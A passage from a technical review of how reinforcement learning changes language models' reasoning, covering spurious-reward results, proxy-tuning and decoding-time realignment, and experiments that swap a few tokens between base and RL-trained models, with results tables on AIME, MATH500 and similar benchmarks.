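The dispute remained open in 2026. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of Qwen2.5 that switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. But it treats as leaked the questions that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it is trying to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination because none of its training datasets are listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That addresses leaked training problems but not leaked test problems.

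*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) reviews clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as explanations. For the starting model's strength, it cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to carry a signal and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. The review doesn't choose among the three explanations because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. It does find agreement that a benchmark released before the model can make any reward look useful.

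Researchers have also started to use the effect as a tool. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses RL with random rewards to test what a model can already do. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a run with spurious rewards as a control in RL experiments. This control shows how much of the gain depends on the reward being correct, which a comparison with the model before RL can't show.

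### How much difficulty matters

A model's success rate on a set of problems does not reliably predict whether sharpening will be enough, although most of these results suggest that sharpening works on easy problems and the task reward is needed on hard ones. Mittal and colleagues also tested the two smaller models on Minerva Math, a set of quantitative problems that the base models solved about as rarely as the 4-billion-parameter model solved the competition problems.

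| Problems and model | Base | Power sampling | Task-reward RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, Llama 3B | 10.8% | 19.3% | 19.2% |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3 4B | 9.4% | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Minerva, Qwen2.5 3B | 23.0% | 30.7% | 27.2% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 4B | 27.6% | 24.4% | 32.2% |

On Minerva, power sampling matched training with the task reward for Llama and beat it for Qwen2.5, even though the base models were usually wrong. Leakage of Minerva problems into the models' training data is unlikely to explain this. When Wu and colleagues gave two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models the first 60% of each Minerva problem, each model correctly completed the text of only about one in 270.

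Sharpening helps when a model's more probable responses tend to be correct, which can be true even when its success rate is low. When a model gives a wrong approach higher probability, only a reward that depends on the answer can reliably correct it. This probably happens more often on competition problems, where an obvious first approach tends to fail. The comparison in the table doesn't isolate this effect, because competition problems also need longer solutions, which make power sampling less accurate, and because the two kinds of problem were tested on different models.

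The task reward's advantage was largest where the model had to find a long solution it didn't already favour. On AIME 2024, the task reward raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 11.4 points, while power sampling lowered it by 1.9. On shorter problems, much of what RL changed was format, consistency or the choice between methods the model already used, and a prompt or decoding rule can often make the same changes.

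## Helpfulness and style: mixing the outputs of a tuned and an untuned model

No program can check whether a reply is helpful or polite, and power sampling beat RL by at most a point on everyday requests. For this kind of behaviour, several decoding methods take their sampling weights from a model that has had post-training (the "tuned" model) and apply them to a different model. These methods test whether the effect of tuning can be separated from the network that learned it.

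### Tuning as a set of ratios

Let π and p be the probabilities that the tuned and base models give a response. At the optimum of RL with a KL penalty of weight β, log(π/p) equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO relies on the same relation. If a small and a large base model were both tuned to the optimum for the same reward and β, their ratios π/p would differ only by a constant factor for each prompt. Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by the small pair's ratios and rescaling would then give the large tuned model's probabilities exactly. Mitchell and colleagues approximate this calculation and call their method emulated fine-tuning.

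In the following example, a model can give only two replies.

| Reply | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Large base × ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Direct | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The odds of a direct reply rise by a factor of 3.5 in both models. The large model still replies directly less often than the small tuned model, because it was more likely to ramble to begin with.

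A sampler can't rescale over all possible responses, so it applies the formula to each next token, adding the difference between the small tuned and small untuned models' logits to the large model's logits. The result is approximate even if the small model was trained perfectly, because the small model's next-token ratios depend on how well its own continuations turn out.

Suppose a solution can begin with method A or method B, and both base models choose each half the time. Method A succeeds 30% of the time in either model, while method B succeeds 10% of the time in the small model and 90% in the large one. With a right/wrong reward and a β of 0.5, the optimal small policy chooses B 36% of the time and the optimal large policy chooses it 70% of the time. But if the large model uses the small pair's ratios token by token, its use of B, its better method, falls from 50% to 36%. This should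 matter less for tone, since a polite opening works equally well for models of either size.

### Borrowing the ratios from a smaller chat model

Mitchell and colleagues tested emulated fine-tuning in 2023 on three model families, using 256 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-4 as the judge. They combined a large base model with the probability ratios between a small tuned model and its untuned version. This achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from replacing the small tuned model with the large one. The reverse, combining a small base model with the ratios from a large pair, mainly improved helpfulness. Only the Llama-2 chat models were trained with RLHF, after supervised tuning on example responses. The other two families had only supervised tuning. The factuality scores are also noisy, since GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether a response contained an error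 in only 61 of 100 cases.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, called the same formula proxy-tuning and tested it on standard benchmarks. They steered larger Llama-2 base models with the ratios between the probabilities of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and those of its base model. On average, this closed 91% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13 billion parameters and 88% at 70 billion. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model, in percent.

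| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B base with 7B ratios | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

The averages overstate the method's benefit, because the untuned model often failed to address the question and the 7-billion-parameter chat model closes much of the gap by itself. A stricter test measures how much of the gap between the small and large chat models the combination closes. It closes 70% on open-ended instructions, but only 31% on GSM8K and 27% on the multiple-choice questions. This pattern fits the idea that borrowed ratios work better for style than for multi-step reasoning.

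In the last row, the combination beats the large chat model, mainly because more of its answers are true (92.3% against 85.8%). Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights directly may damage some of its knowledge, which proxy-tuning leaves intact.

These ratios compare a chat model with a model with no post-training, so they combine the effects of supervised tuning and RLHF. The results therefore can't show how much of the transferred effect came from RL.

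Other proxy-tuning experiments involved no RL. One fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to GSM8K problems, then used it to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model. The combination scored 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the small model alone and 67.9% for a large model tuned directly. More than 99.7% of the combination's responses marked the final answer with four hash signs, an unusual convention from the dataset, although only the small model had been trained on it. So the ratios can make even very unlikely tokens common.

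Transfer was less useful for programming, where the small model had been further pretrained on code. On HumanEval, the 13-billion-parameter combination solved 65.7% of problems within ten attempts, while the small code model alone solved 68.9%.

Proxy-tuning normally requires all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens. It takes the ratios between the predictions of a tuned and an untuned 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and applies them to Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family. The combined model consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

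### Changing the strength of tuning

The same ratios can also make tuning stronger or weaker without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mix a tuned model with its own base model:

p(y)^(1−λ) × π(y)^λ, rescaled

This equals the base model's probability times the ratio π/p raised to the power λ. At the optimum, the ratio is proportional to exp(r/β), so raising it to λ gives exp(λr/β). The mixture is therefore exactly the RL optimum for a penalty of β/λ, and sampling from it doesn't require computing the reward. Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model and 2 gives the result of training with half the penalty. In the earlier example, where a β of 0.5 raised the success rate from 20% to 65%, a λ of 2 would raise it to 93%.

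This result holds for whole responses. In practice, the method only approximates it by mixing the logits at each token. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The base model chooses each opening half the time, and β is 0.5. With λ = 2, the exact mixture chooses the riskier opening 79% of the time, but the token-by-token version chooses it 70% of the time. They differ because the tuned model's probability for an opening depends on an average over its continuations. The token-by-token version squares this average, while the exact mixture squares each continuation's value before averaging.

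Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing the mixtures with models that they retrained with different penalties. In the first test, a small summarisation model was rewarded only for summaries with a length between 40 and 50. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar rewards and length distributions. In the second, a larger model learned to summarise Reddit posts using a reward model trained on human preferences. They varied λ from 0.5 to 10 and used another language model, PaLM 2, to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even when λ was above 1. Both sets of results also showed that the original penalty had been too strong.

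This is better evidence about RL than the chat-model experiments provide, because the model without RL in each pair had already had supervised tuning, so the ratios reflect only the effect of RL. But the tasks were simple, and the models were small by current standards.

A large λ can also exaggerate flaws in the tuned model. Another experiment used RLHF to train a model to rewrite arguments for and against a policy without adding new claims. The model invented less material at λ = 2 than at low values, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

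Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed for generation. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to reproduce the mixture. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the idea to image generation by mixing the distributions of diffusion models, and finds that values of λ between 0 and 1 are the most stable.

### How many tokens tuning changes

If tuning mostly affects style, it should change relatively few tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured this on 1,000 prompts in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023).

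1. Let the tuned model write a response by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, give the base model the same prompt and the text so far.
3. Find where the tuned model's token ranks among the base model's predictions.

Of the tokens produced by the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, 77.7% were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the words that introduce a list or a refusal. The two models differed most near the start of a response. Results were similar for two other pairs of models in which the tuned model had only supervised tuning.

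Changing a small share of tokens can greatly change the distribution over whole responses. In a 250-token reply, 7.8% is about 20 tokens. If the base model gave each of these a 5% chance, the probability of it producing all 20 would be about 10⁻²⁶. Best-of-n would almost never find such a reply, even though most of its tokens are unchanged. The measurement also overstates how well the base model would do by itself, because the base model is always continuing text that the tuned model wrote.

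*Nudging* (2024) uses the finding to reduce the computation needed for decoding. A large base model writes most of the response, and a small tuned model supplies words wherever the large model's most likely token has a probability below a set threshold. This changes about 10% of the tokens. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of tuning that consists of simple shifts between tokens, and reports that this part can be extracted from a small model and applied to a larger one.

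### How far a prompt can go

A prompt can also change a model's output distribution without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example exchanges in about 1,000 tokens. They had OpenAI models score responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the average scores.

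| Model | Untuned, simple template | Untuned, URIAL prompt | Tuned | Type of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | Supervised, then RLHF |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | Supervised, then RLHF |
| Mistral-7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 | Supervised |

For Llama-2-7B, the prompt achieves 91% of the gain from tuning, and for the larger model it achieves slightly more than the full gain. Much of the seemingly large effect of tuning, including in the proxy-tuning results, may therefore be due to using the untuned model without a good prompt.

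The prompt still relied on tuned models. Lin and colleagues adapted its instructions from Llama-2-chat and wrote the example answers in a style inspired by ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also used their token measurements to choose stylistic phrases. The base model could follow the style once it had examples, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have found that style without a tuned model.

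Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried the prompt on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. On the first reply, the prompted base models were competitive but scored below the official tuned versions, except for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B. On the second reply, they did significantly worse, perhaps because the prompt contained no examples of longer conversations. Lin and colleagues also say that programming, mathematics and agents that interact with an environment may still need tuning.

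### Transferring the effect of RL on reasoning

More recent work applies the same method to reasoning models, some of which had RL with no supervised tuning first. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the ratios from Qwen2.5 models trained this way to larger Qwen2.5 base models. Because the two models in each pair differ only in RL, the ratios reflect only the effect of RL. The table shows pass@1 in percent, averaged over 32 runs except for the base model, which used greedy decoding.

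| Problems | 32B base | 14B RL alone | 32B base with 14B ratios | 32B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |

Across these five sets and GSM8K, the average recovery rate was 84.8%. It fell to 63.4% when the ratios came from a 7-billion-parameter pair, but the same pair gave 83.9% on a 14-billion-parameter base model, so the transfer seems to work better when the models are closer in size. On MATH500, the combination closed 81% of the gap between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter RL models, but on AIME it closed only 30%. On harder problems, the large model may be able to use methods that the small one can't complete, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

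The combination also kept more variety than direct RL. When each model had several attempts at a problem, up to 32, the combination solved at least as many problems as the large RL model on every benchmark. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that mixing models with different knowledge may produce this variety.

These results show that reweighting a larger model's outputs can transfer to it much of the effect of RL on a smaller model. The larger model then doesn't need the same training, but the smaller one still does.

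*ProxyThinker* (2025) found a similar effect in models that reason about images. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL brought a larger base model to the level of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a visual mathematics benchmark. The strength of the ratios was the best of 15 values tried on that same benchmark, so the comparison is somewhat optimistic.

The gains were smaller in another test, where the models differed much more in size. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Their main small model had learned long reasoning through supervised tuning on DeepSeek-R1's responses. Steering with it raised the large model's score on AIME 2024 from 14.6% to 22.5%. Over six benchmarks, it closed 30% of the gap between the large model and a 32-billion-parameter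 model tuned on the same kind of responses.

They also tried two small models trained with RL. One was the model Wang and colleagues had trained on a single problem, and the other had much more extensive RL. The small models raised the large models' scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 by 1.7 to 2.9 points, or four to seven more correct responses out of 240. The recovery rate can't be calculated because there was no 32-billion-parameter model with the same RL training for comparison.

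It is also unclear whether RL on reasoning changes style the way chat tuning does. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' token measurement on reasoning and mathematics problems and found that GRPO changed the base model's token choices much less than supervised tuning did. But *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the token patterns in chat models suggest.

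Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues tested whether words such as "Wait" improve reasoning just by making the model continue. When they replaced the model's end marker with "Wait", its responses became longer but were generally less accurate than with the small model's ratios, and it often repeated the same conclusion. The ratios also made such words more common, but in addition affected when the large model used them and what it wrote next.

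## Replacing a few tokens with the RL model's choices

In open models trained on mathematics, RL leaves most next-token predictions almost unchanged. If the base model writes a response but takes the RL model's token at the few positions where the two clearly differ, it gets most of RL's gain in accuracy. Swapping individual tokens shows where in a response the gain comes from, which proxy-tuning and similar methods can't do because they adjust the probabilities at every token. It also shows what a substitute for the RL model would have to supply to get the same gain using less compute.

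### Comparing two models on the same text

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, had an RL model write solutions to AIME problems. At each position, they compared the next-token distributions of the base model and the RL model given the same preceding text. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2, or 0.69, if they have no tokens in common. For example, if the base model gives "So" 60% and "Wait" 40%, and the RL model gives them 20% and 80%, the JS divergence is 0.086.

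Both RL models were trained from Qwen2.5-32B. SimpleRL used GRPO, and DAPO used a variant with no KL penalty and looser clipping, which let one batch of responses raise a token's probability further. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Meng and colleagues calculated these figures after applying a nucleus cut-off of 0.7, which excluded the least likely tokens, but the pattern was similar without the cut-off.

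The average divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions the base model was uncertain about, while DAPO also changed some it was confident about.

Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than RL did, as *The Imitation Game* also found. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the supervised model learned to imitate 42,000 responses from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while the RL models trained on their own samples. Learning to write like another model may require more changes whatever the training method. A cleaner comparison would fine-tune the base model on its own correct responses.

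Meng and colleagues also looked at which tokens gained probability where the JS divergence was above 0.1. The RL model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. In around 30% of cases, it was already the base model's top token, so RL had changed only the probabilities and not which token ranked first. RL therefore mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model.

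However, about 5% of the DAPO model's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model, compared with almost none of the SimpleRL model's. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare cases may still matter, since the stronger model had more of them. In a separate comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models, training with looser clipping also promoted unlikely tokens more often, and these are the tokens clipping holds back most.

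### Swapping tokens in both directions

Meng and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether these positions account for the gain in accuracy. In the first, the base model wrote the response, but the RL model supplied the next token wherever the JS divergence exceeded a threshold. The second reversed the models' roles. They also varied the maximum number of replaced tokens, after which the model writing the response finished it alone.

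The table shows how many swaps per response it took to roughly match the other model's accuracy. The counts exclude swaps where both models produced the same token.

| RL model and problems | Base | RL | RL tokens in base text | Accuracy | Base tokens in RL text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 25.5% | 38 (3.9%) | Over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | Under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% | 12.7% | 13 (1.5%) | Over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | Under 4% |
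| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 44.8% | 280 (7.8%) | Over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | Under 8.5% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 32.0% | 230 (6.5%) | Over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | Under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain doesn't depend on one decisive token.

The first experiment was bound to succeed to some extent, because a procedure that copies the RL model wherever the two models differ noticeably should be about as accurate as the RL model. The informative result is how few swaps this took. In two of the four cases, the mixture scored slightly higher than the RL model, but with 30 problems per year, differences of one or two points mean little.

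The second experiment is harder to interpret because the RL model would rarely write many of the base tokens substituted at these positions. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from having to continue from unfamiliar text, and not from losing a good choice. Meng and colleagues report that most of the substituted tokens were plausible, and that a human reader would often consider the two options interchangeable. The models' solutions therefore seem sensitive even to small changes in wording.

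*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for four pairs of models, replacing the base model's token with the RL model's at 1% to 4% of positions reproduced the RL model's accuracy on MATH500 exactly. This match is almost automatic under the greedy decoding they used. The procedure takes the RL model's token wherever the two models' top tokens differ, so the result is the RL model's own response. This would be true even if the models differed at half the positions. The control experiment is more useful, because it showed that inserting a random alternative from the base model's top 20 tokens instead gave accuracy no better than the base model's.

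### The opening word and the later choices

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.6 wherever the two models had the same top token. Where the top tokens differed, they used the RL model's top token. This is the token-substitution method that recovered 90.5% of RL's gain with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. It replaced about 250 tokens per response, or 4%. On MATH500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

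On AIME, every response produced this way began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested how much of the gain came from that word alone and how much from the later tokens.

| How the response is written | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using the base model's own top token where the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
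| Base model, using the RL model's top token where the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Starting the response with the single word "Alright" gives 35% of RL's gain, perhaps partly because it gets the model to begin answering. "Alright" replaced "To" in about half the responses, but in 43% it replaced "Assistant", which looks like a continuation of the chat format instead of the start of a solution. Zhang and colleagues also cite *Base models can reason by taking a cue from training data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), which found that a short opening of this kind recovers much of RL's gain.

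The third row tests whether any rule that commits to the most likely token might help, since sampling at an uncertain position sometimes picks a poor one. Using the base model's own top token at these positions added only 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs (the base model's score ranged from 8.2% to 10.3%). Using the RL model's tokens instead added another 3.7 points. So which token the model commits to matters most after the opening. The opening and the later tokens may not contribute independently, because the later tokens could be less useful after a different opening.

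Zhang and colleagues then examined 38 correct responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The responses contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text, an average of about 240 per response. About three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and another 12% changed the formatting of the mathematics. Opening words, pauses such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" made up only 2.6%. The counts don't show which replacements were necessary.

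In one example, a replacement helped correct a count of the integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families, and the response had added 51 pairs in one to 67 in the other to get 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new heading, but the RL model's choice, "Wait", replaced it. The response then included a check for overlap, which found one pair in both families and led to the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of this check, though it never reached 117 in 16 attempts on its own.

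On a geometry problem, the base model questioned a wrong assumption after a similar "Wait", but then kept the assumption and gave a wrong answer. Even a well-placed "Wait" helps only if the base model can reason correctly from there.

### Inserting "Wait" by rule

If RL taught the model to check its work more often, inserting more words such as "Wait" might have the same effect. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) offer a different hypothesis in *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when*. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, mainly learn when to use behaviours such as backtracking, which base models already have. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, cite the paper as evidence that adjusting a base model's internal activations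 can induce backtracking without changing its weights.

Zhang and colleagues tried several rules that insert the RL model's reflective words without running the RL model.

| Rule applied to the base model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No rule | 10.0% |
| Write "Wait" when a new heading would follow a formula | 4.5% |
| Write "Re" at similar points | 4.3% |
| Both of these | 2.3% |
| Write "Wait" whenever it is among the five most likely tokens | 6.3% |
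| Make "Re" more likely without forcing it | 8.5% |

None of the rules helped, and those that forced a word clearly lowered accuracy. Under the top-five rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the RL model uses "Wait" 5.7 times per response. The base model may give "Wait" a high probability mainly when its reasoning is already going wrong, so the rule would fire most often in responses that were going to fail anyway. That could explain part of this pattern, but not why overall accuracy fell.

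These failures fit the view that timing matters, since a fixed rule interrupts correct and incorrect reasoning alike. But they don't establish it, because the rules were crude and a better one might work. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more direct test that would keep only the reflective words the RL model chooses, at the positions where it chooses them, and compare the results with those from a rule that inserts the same words equally often. If the well-timed words recovered most of the gain, the thousands of ordinary wording changes would be incidental. Otherwise, "learning when" would be an incomplete description of what RL taught this model.

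### Accuracy without the loss of variety

The variety that token substitution preserves matters more as the number of attempts per problem grows.

| Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Token substitution | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

With 256 attempts, substitution led the RL model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was nearly as large but less certain (−0.3 to 10.7). Access to two models isn't enough to explain the lead. Zhang and colleagues also tried using a single model for each whole response, choosing the RL model 92% of the time and the base model otherwise. This had the same pass@1 as token substitution but solved only 61.5% of the problems in 256 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed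 a similar pattern.

These comparisons count attempts, but each substituted attempt requires both models to process every token. So 128 substituted attempts take about as much computation as 256 attempts by the RL model, and more than 256 attempts by the base model, whose responses are about half as long. At those numbers of attempts, the three methods are practically equal, at 61.0%, 61.4% and 61.6%. Substitution therefore isn't a better way to search for answers, but it shows that a model can make most of the choices that raise accuracy without becoming as repetitive as this RL model.

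### Why few tokens can still mean a large change

Akgül and colleagues conclude that RL selects among options the base model already had and doesn't add capability. The small number of changed tokens is, by itself, weak evidence for this.

One reason is that every replaced token becomes part of the text that the base model continues. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, replacing 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the average response length, bringing it close to the RL model's. The base model wrote the other 96%, but much of that was text it would have been unlikely to write without the replacements.

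Small local changes also add up over a whole response, as they do in chat tuning, so a response can be very unlikely under the base model even when every token in it is plausible. Even if the base model gave each of the 38 replaced tokens in the SimpleRL experiment a 30% chance, the probability of it making all 38 choices would be about 10⁻²⁰. The base model could still solve the problem, since many other responses may also be correct.

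A change to a model can be large even when it is concentrated in a few tokens. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses sampled from the first model. If 40 tokens in a 1,000-token response have a divergence of 1 and the other 960 have a divergence of 0.001, the total is about 41, and nearly all of it comes from 4% of the tokens.

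Meng and colleagues use the same identity to bound how much the mixture of models can differ from the RL model. If they swap every token where the KL divergence exceeds a threshold, the total divergence is at most the threshold multiplied by the number of tokens they leave alone. With a threshold of 0.03 and 1,000 such tokens, the bound is 30, which is too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. They note that the average divergence at those positions is typically far below the threshold. The bound therefore adds little to the measured accuracies as evidence that the remaining tokens hardly matter.

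An experiment with two very different models gives the best reason for caution. Shen, Sheng and colleagues had a base model with 0.6 billion parameters write solutions, and a thinking model with 8 billion parameters supply the tokens where the two strongly disagreed. These were only about 8% of tokens, yet with them the small model recovered most of the larger model's accuracy and did better than a post-trained model of its own size.

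The share of replaced tokens is about the same when the replacements come from a model 13 times the small model's size as it is for DAPO, where both models have the same number of parameters. Models given the same text often seem to differ on only a few tokens, because most tokens in a solution follow easily from what comes before. A small share of replaced tokens therefore doesn't show that the small model already had the larger model's abilities, or indicate how hard the remaining choices were to learn.

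The swaps show that the base model can carry out most of a solution once another model has made certain choices. Those choices may be mainly about planning. In Shen, Sheng and colleagues' data, words related to planning were 1.9% of all tokens but 14.1% of the tokens with the strongest disagreement, most of which came early in the response. The replacements in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were more spread out: they were about twice as frequent in the first tenth of a response as in the second half, but half of them came after the first 40%. A method that guides only the opening plan would therefore miss many later choices, though some of those may not matter.

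### Whether something cheaper could make the choices

A substitute for the RL model would have to find the right positions and then pick the right tokens. Finding the positions is fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where the base and RL models' predictions differed most, then tried to identify them from the base model alone. The base model's uncertainty about the next token was higher at a marked position than at an unmarked one about 95% of the time. A small classifier that used six measurements from the base model ranked the marked position higher 97% or 98% of the time. But when the classifier was set to catch 90% of the marked positions, about 40% of the positions it flagged were false alarms.

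Akgül and colleagues showed that such imperfect detection can be good enough. They used the RL model's token wherever the base model's uncertainty exceeded a fixed threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed. This applied to between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. The method matched the RL model's accuracy for one of the four model pairs, came close for another, and clearly improved on the base model for the other two.

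Choosing the tokens is much harder. Random alternatives didn't work, the base model's top token helped little, and power sampling applied only at the flagged positions didn't help. Trying every combination is impossible, because 240 positions with only two candidates each give about 10⁷² combinations. A sampler would have to judge each choice as it went along, so, like sequential Monte Carlo, it would need reliable look-ahead estimates.

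A small learned component may be able to store the change that RL makes. Akgül and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the base model, to match the RL model's predictions on its responses to 100 problems. The adapter had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model, but it matched the RL model's accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K. Because the adapter learned from a model that had already been through RL, this result doesn't show that the change is easy to discover.

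Their other method, ReasonMaxxer, tries to discover the right choices without an RL model.

1. Sample several responses from the base model to each of a set of problems, and check the answers.
2. Keep the problems where some responses are correct and others are wrong.
3. Find the positions in those responses where the base model was uncertain.
4. Train the model to favour tokens at those positions that led to correct answers, and to avoid those that led to wrong ones. Keep its predictions elsewhere close to the original.

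Akgül and colleagues report that this matched or beat RL on six mathematics benchmarks, with models from three families. It needed tens of problems and a few minutes on one GPU, at about a thousandth of RL's training cost. The idea has some support from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which they cite as finding that RL works as well when its updates use only the tokens where the model is uncertain.

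The comparison used publicly available RL models trained with different recipes, so it doesn't show that ReasonMaxxer would match the best RL run on the same data. Training on even a single problem can produce large gains on such benchmarks, partly by fixing the format of answers. Success with tens of problems therefore may not mean that the model learned to make better decisions.

Even if the result holds, ReasonMaxxer is a form of training that takes less compute than RL, not a way to sample from an unchanged model. It still needs an answer checker to learn which tokens to prefer. It also discards every problem that the base model never solves in the initial samples, so it can't learn directly from them.

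## Problems the base model almost never solves

Reweighting can only raise probabilities that are already above zero, so problems the base model almost never solves are the hardest test for changed sampling. If RL trained a model to solve such problems reliably without outside help, ordinary sampling from the base model could not match it in any practical number of attempts. Published tests rarely show ordinary RLVR doing this, and it often makes rare solutions even rarer. The clearest gains on such problems come from training on solutions from an outside expert.

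### Zero successes and zero probability

Under plain sampling, a correct solution can be too unlikely to ever appear, even though its probability is almost never exactly zero. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 23% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.03%. Both models would usually score zero on a test with 256 attempts, although the second needs a thousand times as many attempts as the first to solve the problem.

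| Attempts | Success rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Highest rate consistent with zero successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47% | 6% | 0.006% | 4.6% |
| 256 | 92% | 23% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | Over 99.9% | 64% | 0.1% | 0.29% |
| 16,384 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1.6% | 0.018% |

The last column gives the success rate at which a model would fail that many times in a row only 5% of the time. A model that fails 256 times in a row could therefore still have a success rate of about 1%.

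Yue and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. A problem that looks impossible for the base model may therefore only need different decoding settings.

### What a pass@k curve can show

If the base model solves more problems than the RL model at some large k, RL has made some problems harder to solve within that many attempts. If the RL model stays ahead up to the largest k tested, RL has made some problems much easier, but the base model might still catch up with more attempts.

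Comparing lists of solved problems gives more detail, but the lists can differ by chance. Suppose two identical models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 256 attempts each, there is a 35% chance that exactly one of them solves it. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so gains minus losses is more informative than the number of gains.

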